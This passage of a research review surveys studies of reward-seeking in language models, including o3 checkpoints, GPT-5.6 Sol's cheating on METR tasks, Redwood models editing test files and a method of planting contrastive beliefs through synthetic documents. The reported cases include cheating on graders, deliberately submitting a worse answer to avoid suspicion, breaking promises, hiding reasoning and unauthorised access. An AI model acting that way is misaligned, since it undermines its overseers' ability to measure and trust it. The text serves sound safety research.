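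Shortcuts that no supervisor saw account for the difference between the two scores, which is about 15 points for both models. But the larger model's visible reward is close to the estimated maximum of 40, which would be hard to reach while incurring penalties in the supervised episodes. It may therefore have learned to take the shortcut only when unsupervised, which is the rule Byrnes expects training to teach. Çağatan and Zhao interpret the result as the same fixation on the shortcut that they saw in smaller models, and they stopped the larger model's training before it had fully settled. Separate shortcut rates for supervised and unsupervised episodes would show whether the model behaved differently when supervised. Even a clear difference might reflect a simple rule, since the supervisor is as visible on the grid as a blue ghost is in Pac-Man.

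*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a cleaner comparison, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The model receives an instruction about what number to give and a hint that an odd number, which the instruction rules out, would earn reward. A checkpoint from late in o3's reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released model.

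The experimenters then varied the label on the hint. The model didn't exploit the hint when it had a negative label such as "cost" or "loss", but increasingly did so over training when the label was "score" or "grade". This counts against the idea that the model simply acts on any clue it finds in a prompt. The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some runs after the experimenters told it that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also did so in some runs when the prompt warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation, often reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

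So the late checkpoint's answers depended on what it believed would be rewarded, at least in this artificial setting. The reason is harder to establish. One commenter argued that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would give itself away so easily, because a schemer would have too much to lose. The post's author replied that the model had so far been trained only for capability, and that this training had never penalized looking misaligned. A model with longer-term aims might also judge, correctly, that nobody would retrain it heavily over a toy example. The author concluded that they couldn't tell what kind of motive the model had.

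Comparisons on more natural tasks are less controlled. In June, the research organisation METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same agent set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs the model looked for information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained material containing the expected answer.

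METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
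| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on the table, a grader that missed the cheating could overstate the model's ability by a factor of more than twenty. If such a grader also supplied the reward signal, training would strengthen the cheating.

Information about a hidden test is useful mainly because the test decides the score, so this behavior is aimed at the grading, unlike the CoinRun agent's run to the right. But METR didn't report results for the same tasks with the grader removed or changed. The behavioral selection model's "kludge", which has a narrow drive to pass tests, might act the same way. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says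 the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Reasoning about the grader

Language models that reason in writing sometimes state what they are trying to do. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on coding tasks had stated in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. Researchers have since counted how often models discuss their graders, including when they don't cheat.

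Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied metagaming in o3 and newer OpenAI models. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model is metagaming if it wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, even if no such tests exist. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

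The researchers examined checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. The model never said this on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Late in training, the model also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was judging it, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. It sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

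The model's reasoning responded to incentives. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being in an evaluation increased over training. When they told it instead that a low score would block deployment, they found no such increase.

Reasoning about the grader became more common in o3 during this period even though successful cheating stayed very rare across the training tasks, so the model was probably not just learning to repeat cheats that had been rewarded. Thinking about the grader can be useful even when the grader is right, because it helps a model work out what a task requires. That matters for Skade's argument, in which the critic moves away from honesty because of the rater's mistakes. In a test that tempted o3 to give a safety board false answers, the model reasoned increasingly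 about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. In many of the alignment tests, that rate rose or stayed high.

Alignment training afterwards had uneven effects:

- In a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%.
- In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
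- In the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations for the apparent success with the falsified log. The model could have learned to act well for good reasons, or it could have learned not to write its metagaming down. They were still working on a way to distinguish between them.

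Such reasoning is rare outside tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in sampled public ChatGPT traffic. The figures come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts an incident from the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's report on its testing of that model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that habitually maximised its visible score would have submitted the perfect answer. Its stated reason was about what a checker would conclude, which is the kind of information Skade expects a critic to use.

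In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

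Learning to cheat may also affect a model's behaviour outside the original tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat in training became more likely to misbehave in other situations. A technique called inoculation prompting can partly prevent this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning, but o3 had seldom cheated successfully in the training they studied, so the two results are compatible. Cheating that earns reward may affect a model's other behaviour in a way that only speculating about the grader does not.

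### Whether the stated reasons explain the actions

All of this evidence is weaker if a model's written reasoning doesn't determine what it does. In Boat Race, for example, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile, noted in its reasoning that it had been doing so, and carried on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's chain of thought often doesn't directly show why the model took a misaligned action. The model may consider many theories about what the task's designers want, then act in a way that several of those theories would justify.

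A model may also describe its own conduct too favorably. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman suggests that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale might be an honest misunderstanding of the task or an excuse, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

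The written reasoning is still relevant. Earlier work on the released version of o3 found that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally influenced how often the model misbehaved. This is much stronger evidence than a quotation, because it shows that the model would have behaved differently without the remark.

The selection of examples is a separate problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* labels its sample transcripts as cherry-picked, and few publications would print unremarkable ones. METR's June progress report (2026) collected incidents from system cards and other public reports, private reports from companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Such a collection shows what models can do but not how often they do it. At the 0.03% rate found in ChatGPT traffic, 100,000 turns would contain about 30 examples of metagaming, enough to make the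 behaviour look common.

Selective publication of transcripts can't explain the trends in o3, such as the increase from 2% to 20.6%, though, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the same tests on successive checkpoints and counted all the samples. Part of that increase could still be in what the model writes down rather than in what affects its decisions.

A transcript that doesn't mention the grader or the test is at least as hard to interpret. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took at least some of those actions without writing about the grader. The activity inside a network may contain information that its text leaves out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned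 being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without mentioning it.

METR took some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, since a company that notices and reports cheating would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed much less open cheating, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

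## Testing a model by changing what it believes is rewarded

As long as the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and one that cares only about its score will pass the same tests. To tell them apart, a tester has to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants, much as researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level in CoinRun.

A model can only act on what it believes the grader wants, so a tester can change that belief without changing the real grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI do this by training models on fictional documents. They measure reward-seeking as how much changing a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences changes its behaviour.

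### The procedure

1. Choose two behaviours that exclude each other. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a for-loop, which takes several lines, or with a comprehension, which takes one.
2. Choose an authority to set against the grader, such as the model's users or its developer.
3. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the other authority prefers for-loops. Have a language model turn the description into thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers.
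4. Finetune a copy of the model on these documents by training it to predict their text, as in pretraining.
5. Finetune another copy on documents from the reverse world, where the grader prefers for-loops and the other authority prefers comprehensions.
6. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The method's full name is contrastive synthetic document finetuning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* uses about 4,600 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for each authority's side of a world. In one document, a video script, an engineer reviewing a colleague's code says that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the quality checks run by OpenAI's graders, compared with about 81% for code in general.

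None of the documents is meant to show an AI system adopting the preferred style. If any did, the model might copy that behavior, and the change would not show whether it was responding to the grader's preferences. The researchers also gave both authorities the same amount of text and described them in a similar tone, so that prominence alone would not determine which one the model followed.

### Why the belief goes into the training and not the prompt

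Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, as in the earlier test that gave o3 a hint about which number would earn reward. But a model may not believe an odd claim in a prompt, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. It may also recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants.

In the prompted version, models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about those preferences. When it did, both an early and a late checkpoint of o3 moved towards the grader's style. The early checkpoint moved further when the preferences were in the system or developer message, but the results were mixed when they were in the user's message. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the two gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 percentage points with the preferences in the user's message. Adding a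 one-line label that hinted at a hidden purpose changed them to −9 and −5.

The researchers rejected the prompted version partly because it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking that they expected over training. That reason is weak on its own, since the test is supposed to measure whether reward-seeking increases. The GPT-5.5 result is a better reason, because a measurement that changes sign when one line is added can't be used to compare models. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to anything stated in a prompt.

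### Why there are two authorities

An early version of the test used documents about only one authority and failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional European regulation that favoured comprehensions. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it started to use comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

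The researchers use the term "belief transfer" for cases where a new belief about what one party wants changes the model's beliefs about what other parties want. A model that cares only about its users could therefore adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumes graders reward what users like. Documents that describe users as having the opposite preference are meant to block that inference.

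The researchers chose coding styles with no right answer, so that a model's choice would depend mostly on whose preference it was following. Besides comprehensions and for-loops, they paired double with single quotation marks, and code that catches errors with code that stops at the first error. Using three pairs also makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one of them.

The tests set the grader against language model users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The EU documents described an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act", which served as a control because there is no obvious reason for such a law to influence a coding model.

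### Calculating the gap

Let f be a behaviour, such as using comprehensions, and ¬f its opposite. G is the grader and D the other authority. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate of f in the copy trained on documents where the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers ¬f. The gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

If one copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers when the grader prefers them, and the other copy uses them in 40% when the grader prefers for-loops, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model followed the other authority's preference instead.

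Percentage points can be misleading when a behaviour is very rare or very common, because its rate has little room to move in one direction. The researchers therefore also calculate the gap in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

A rise from 50% to 54% and a rise from 1% to 5% are both 4 percentage points, but the first changes the log-odds by 0.16 and the second by 1.65. If a model shows the behaviour in none or all of its answers, the log-odds are infinite. To avoid this, the researchers add one imaginary answer with the behaviour and one without before calculating the rate.

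### Checking the test on models with known aims

The researchers tested the method on three model organisms built from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each one, they instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve one of these authorities in tasks where the three called for different behavior. They kept the attempts where it complied, rewrote the reasoning so that the model presented the aim as its own, and trained a fresh copy on the edited attempts.

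On a set of short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each of the three organisms was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing organism had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions. In three further coding evaluations, the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing organisms again favoured the right authority, but the user-pleasing organism slightly favoured the grader whenever the grader opposed the user.

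The researchers blame this organism rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so training had to overcome that preference, and more training data reduced the problem in preliminary experiments. They also describe the user-pleasing organism as the least well trained of the three. When asked directly, it named users as its target 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing organism named the grader 99% of the time. But in tasks where the authorities disagreed, it chose its target's option 72% of the time, compared with 67% and 70% for the other two. With only 54 samples per organism, those figures are practically the same, so only its answers about itself support the claim that it was poorly trained.

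Compared with the original model, the user-pleasing organism moved towards users on all four evaluations. The test detected the change in its aims, but on three evaluations it misidentified which authority the organism favoured. A tester who ran it once on an unfamiliar model and found a small gap in the grader's favour could conclude little from it. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, because a bias in the documents should affect both.

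Almost every reported figure comes from a single finetuning run, so it matters how much results vary between runs. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the rates differed by at most 6 points. That probably understates the variation, because any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The five runs also used an earlier version of the training recipe.

### How o3 changed during reinforcement learning

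The researchers then tested four checkpoints from the capability-only part of o3's reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 models, one for each combination of the six possible pairs of the four authorities, three coding styles and two directions. They evaluated all 144 models on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these included an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but in this part of the study they scored only the style of the code.

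On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. The table gives the estimated probability that it grew.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
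| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is mixed on two of these evaluations. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The researchers don't know why, but suggest these tasks may prompt less reward-seeking or remind the model of the documents less often. On the ten tasks not shown separately, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons. All these probabilities account for the limited number of answers in each evaluation but not for differences between finetuning runs, so even a probability of 1.000 doesn't make the increase certain.

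The average gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two authorities, so the change in the model depended mostly on who the grader was.

### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards breaking it

Coding style is useful for measuring whose preference a model follows, but it has no moral content, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty opposed to task completion. In one world, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other world reverses these preferences.

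The models then received a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get permission to do the work, a model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

Four simple motives would produce different patterns:

| What guides the model | Breaks the promise when the grader wants completion and the leadership wants honesty | Breaks the promise when the preferences are reversed |
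|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | Often | Rarely |
| The leadership's preference | Rarely | Often |
| Honesty itself | Rarely | Rarely |
| A habit of finishing tasks | Often | Often |

The last two motives both give a gap near zero, so the tester also needs the two rates to tell an honest model from one that always breaks its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
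|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, which differ by about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, which differ by about 0.75. So the belief that the grader wanted completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late.

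The late checkpoint is close to the first pattern in the table. It kept its promise 91% of the time even though it had learned from the documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. A model guided by the leadership would have broken its promise more often in that world. The same contrast between the checkpoints appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

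The late checkpoint of o3 already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before any finetuning, so these figures don't show that the documents taught it to lie. Documents in which the grader wanted completion barely changed that rate, while documents in which it wanted honesty cut it to 9%. Perhaps the model already expected its grader to reward finished tasks, which it could have learned from training on automatic coding tests. In that case, only the honesty documents gave it new information.

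For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it had started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made any model think more about keeping promises. If the documents had a similar effect on the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewarded completion must have offset it.

This result comes closer to Skade's question than the coding styles do, but it doesn't quite match his case. Skade's raters want honesty and reward falsehoods by mistake, whereas the grader in the documents knowingly rewards a broken promise. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This doesn't show whether it would also exploit a well-meaning grader's false beliefs, but documents about such mistakes could test that.

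### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had rewarded them on coding tasks whenever their code passed the tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. A model that had learned only this habit would have no reason to change its coding style to suit the grader, but a model that sought reward in general would.

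On the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. This difference between the models fits Redwood's independent impression that its gpt-oss-120b model began seeking reward faster and more openly. The documents didn't mention editing tests or any other cheat these models had learned, so the result suggests that training on exploitable tasks made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

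The gpt-oss-120b cheat also gave an odd sign of that interest. After finetuning on documents about a single authority, it gave no usable answer to 23 of 96 simple questions about the documents. Instead, it typically tried to look up the answer in files or on websites, which it couldn't access.

The pattern was similar on most of the other evaluations, but for Kimi K2.5 the gaps were smaller or negative on the task with the promise. Kimi almost never wrote code to catch errors on that task, whichever documents it had read, so those estimates were very uncertain. Two models are also too few to show how often cheating turns into general reward-seeking. Still, this is the strongest check on the method, because another organisation trained the models and the researchers reused their documents without adjusting them.

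### Other explanations for the increase in o3

The late checkpoint might simply have responded more strongly to all the documents. The fairly flat gaps in the pairs without the grader are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out. Suppose the grader's documents shift the log-odds of a style by 3 and every other authority's documents shift them by 1. When the grader opposes users, the net shift is 2 toward the style in one copy and 2 away from it in the other, so the gap is 4. When users oppose the leadership, the shifts cancel and the gap is 0. If a later checkpoint responds twice as strongly to every document, the first gap doubles to 8 and the second stays at 0, although the grader's influence is still three times that of any other authority.

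There is some evidence of a stronger response. In the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning on the ten ethically loaded tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' content about 11% of the time, and the early one about 1%. To check whether this difference explained the larger gap, the researchers kept only the answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the grader's opponents. But the filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of those ten tasks, and none on several, so the average covered only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations.

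The models could answer direct questions about the documents about equally well at every checkpoint. While coding, however, they mentioned almost only the grader's preference. This weakens the protection against belief transfer, because a model that recalls only that the grader likes single quotes isn't knowingly choosing the grader over the leadership and might just take single quotes to be good style.

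The researchers suggest instead that models best recall the preferences of the authority they care about. The leadership-pleasing organism was almost always right about what the leadership wanted, but in one pairing it was right about EU law only 27% of the time. After training on the same EU documents alone, it was right every time. Selective recall may therefore be a symptom of reward-seeking and not just a flaw in the test. In one published transcript, the late o3 checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader would fail it if it didn't finish, and then breaks its promise. This transcript is also cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often the model recalls both sides.

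They rule out some simpler explanations more convincingly. The gap still grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds, or included garbled answers. They also searched about 80,000 answers from all the finetuned models for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake, and found one, but a model could have had doubts without writing them down.

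The documents about graders may have become relatively more believable during training, a possibility that is harder to rule out. After many coding tasks, a model might find it plausible that a grader checks quotation marks and implausible that OpenAI's executives do. When the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, the late one gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about every authority, with no clear advantage for the grader. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because such ratings may not match what a model absorbs in finetuning. The grader may also be a more natural source of coding rules than the other authorities. Comparing the grader with Python's official style guide would test this, but the researchers haven't yet done so.

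### What the test can't distinguish

Højmark and colleagues deliberately count two kinds of model as reward-seekers. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it to serve some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. Both follow the grader in this test, so a large gap doesn't show whether a model is a schemer. The two might differ only when the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about. Researchers could test this by adding documents explaining that nobody uses the grader's scores to change or select models. An instrumental reward-seeker would then have less reason to follow the grader, while a terminal one might continue.

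A model might also follow the grader out of a kind of obedience to OpenAI, because the documents describe the grader as OpenAI's and the model has learned to put OpenAI's rules ahead of users' wishes. The researchers saw this sort of reasoning in early versions of their model organisms. Obedience is a less natural explanation when the grader opposes OpenAI's own leadership, so that conflict is more informative than one between the grader and users.

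The increase over training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. It doesn't show how a chatbot would treat human raters in ordinary conversation. The figures for o3 also don't describe the version OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. The published gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points for comprehensions, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models, but the researchers didn't run the honesty test on it.

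A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that the documents and training recipe needed a lot of adjustment before the test worked reliably. With an unfamiliar model, a tester couldn't easily tell whether the model wasn't seeking reward or the training had failed to instil the belief. More capable models might also detect that their training had included false documents, and hide their preferences.

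### A proposal for systems with a separate critic

The experiments measured the behavior of whole language models and did not measure a critic's scores. The same contrast could be adapted to a system like Skade's chatbot, in which a critic scores drafts using a world model's predictions. The test described below is a proposal with invented numbers, and Højmark and colleagues did not run it.

The tester would finetune two copies of the world model and leave the critic unchanged. From the documents, copy 1 would learn that the rater thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and copy 2 that the rater knows it isn't. The critic would then score the drafts "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't" with each copy. The critic's gap would be

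[V₁(yes) − V₁(no)] − [V₂(yes) − V₂(no)]

where V₁ and V₂ are its scores with copies 1 and 2. For the small critic from the earlier examples, whose score is w₁ times truth plus w₂ times the rater's belief, the first bracket equals w₂ − w₁ and the second equals −(w₁ + w₂). The gap is therefore 2w₂, exactly twice the weight on the rater's belief.

| Weights on truth and belief | Yes minus no, copy 1 | Yes minus no, copy 2 | Critic's gap |
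|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.5625 and 0.4375 | −0.125 | −1 | 0.875 |

The last row uses the small critic's weights after two mistaken ratings. The critic still scores the true answer higher with both copies, so a tester who checked only which draft won would think it honest. But the gap shows that the rater's belief already has a large influence.

Belief transfer could spoil this test too. If the documents also convinced copy 1 that the Wall is visible from the Moon, a critic that used only truth would have a gap of 2, the same gap as a critic that used only the rater's belief. The tester should include the correct fact in both sets of documents and check that both copies still predict that the Wall can't be seen in a photograph taken from the Moon.

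Finetuning might also alter the world model's internal activity in ways that make the critic's scores unreliable, so the tester should check that scores for drafts on unrelated subjects stay about the same. The check would be harder for a critic trained with PPO. Such a critic is usually a single network that both represents the situation and scores it, so finetuning it on documents could change how it assigns scores as well as what it believes. With either kind of critic, the tester should also observe the whole system's behavior, because the CoinRun agent ran straight past the point its critic scored highest.

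## Looking for the grader inside the network

A researcher with access to a network's weights can look for the grader directly instead of inferring its influence from behaviour. As the network runs, it produces activations, which are vectors of numbers that its later layers take as input. If a critic tracks the grader, its score must depend on some representation of the grader's approval in these activations, and not just on a representation of the answer's truth or benefit to the user.

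### Reading a network and changing it

The simplest tool for reading activations is the linear probe. The researcher records the activation vector h for many examples and labels each one, say by whether the rater believes the draft. She then fits a direction u and a constant c so that

u · h + c

is high for "yes" examples and low for "no" examples. If the probe still works on new examples, the activations contain the information. They may contain it for reasons unrelated to the critic, since a world model that predicts users' replies has to represent their beliefs anyway.

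To learn whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change it. One method is steering, which adds a vector v to the activations while the network runs, or subtracts it:

h → h − k·v

Here k sets the strength. Researchers often get v by recording activations on two matched pieces of text, only one of which involves the concept, and taking the difference. If subtracting v changes the output, the output depends on something that v alters. But steering strongly with any vector can disrupt a network, so careful experimenters also steer with vectors unrelated to the concept as a control.

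The small critic from the earlier examples, with its two inputs for truth and the rater's belief, shows why both steps are needed.

| Weights on truth and belief | Accuracy of a probe for the rater's belief | Change in score when belief goes from 1 to 0 | Change in score when truth goes from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| 0 and 1 | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5625 and 0.4375 | 100% | −0.4375 | −0.5625 |

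The probe works perfectly on all three critics because it reads their input. Only the interventions tell them apart.

In a real network, the researcher first has to find the two inputs. Suppose she trains a truth probe on conversations in which the raters were always right. Truth and belief have the same value in every example, so the probe may learn an equal mixture of the two. If she then steers by subtracting 0.5 from both inputs, the score falls by 0.5 × (w₁ + w₂), which is 0.5 for every critic in the table, so she can't tell which input matters. She needs examples in which the two differ, such as the same true claim about the Great Wall shown to an astronomer and to someone who believes the myth.

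### What a CoinRun critic responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) inspected a critic trained on CoinRun, the game in which later agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. They trained one network with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network took a single small image of the game and produced both action probabilities and the critic's value. The only reward was a fixed bonus for getting the coin, so the value was in effect the chance of finishing the level, discounted for time.

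The researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the value. They found features for coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. These features also explained some of the critic's mistakes. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. Another time, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

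To check these readings, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights by hand to make it ignore one kind of hazard. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted its failures by what it collided with.

| Network | Lost to buzzsaws | Lost to enemies moving left | Lost to enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
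| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits did mostly what the researchers intended. Some of the extra losses to enemies moving right may come from enemies that turned around. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited network did. The network evidently had another way of detecting buzzsaws. A chatbot's critic could likewise represent its rater in several ways, so a small effect from removing one representation would not show that the rater hardly matters.

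The effects of the edits were measured by how well the agent played, which depends on the actor. These results are therefore less direct evidence about the critic, although the actor and critic used the same hidden layers.

Such features can also be mislabeled in a way that normal levels never reveal. In the levels Hilton and colleagues used, the coin was always at the end, so a feature that looked like a coin detector might partly have detected the coin's usual surroundings. Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents and had to move the coin to discover how little it affected the critic's score. A feature that researchers label "honesty" because it is active on true answers that raters approved could be mislabeled in the same way.

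More features were interpretable when training was more varied. Two researchers judged the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. On average, they considered about 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and about 84% after training on 100,000. With only 100 levels, the critic seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues call the link between diversity and interpretability "highly unproven", and the judges could partly guess which networks had been trained on more levels, which could have biased their ratings. If the link holds for language models, varied training, which may favour reward-seeking, could also make reward-seeking easier to find.

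CoinRun has no rater whose approval could differ from the truth, so this work shows how to inspect a critic but doesn't answer the question about chatbots. Researchers can also inspect the learned reward function that produces the reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argued that people need ways to audit these functions because current methods may fail to learn what users prefer.

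### Unspoken signs of the grader in Claude

The most detailed published evidence on large language models comes from Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models, and it concerns the whole model rather than a separate critic.

During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, early versions of the model sometimes wrote about graders that nobody had mentioned. One version, while adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, listed what "the grader" would probably check. Another had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user, it speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports no clear examples of open reasoning about graders in the final model.

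Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders that the model never wrote down. It used a natural language autoencoder, a network trained to turn an activation vector into a short description in words. The procedure had four steps:

1. Sample tens of thousands of training episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning.
2. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's side of each episode and have the autoencoder describe the activations there.
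3. Have a Claude-based classifier judge whether each description reflects reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric.
4. Have a second classifier judge whether the model was exploiting the grader, in the sense of adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended.

The first classifier found grader awareness in about 5% of episodes, with no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's text. The second found exploitation in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, but that figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates.

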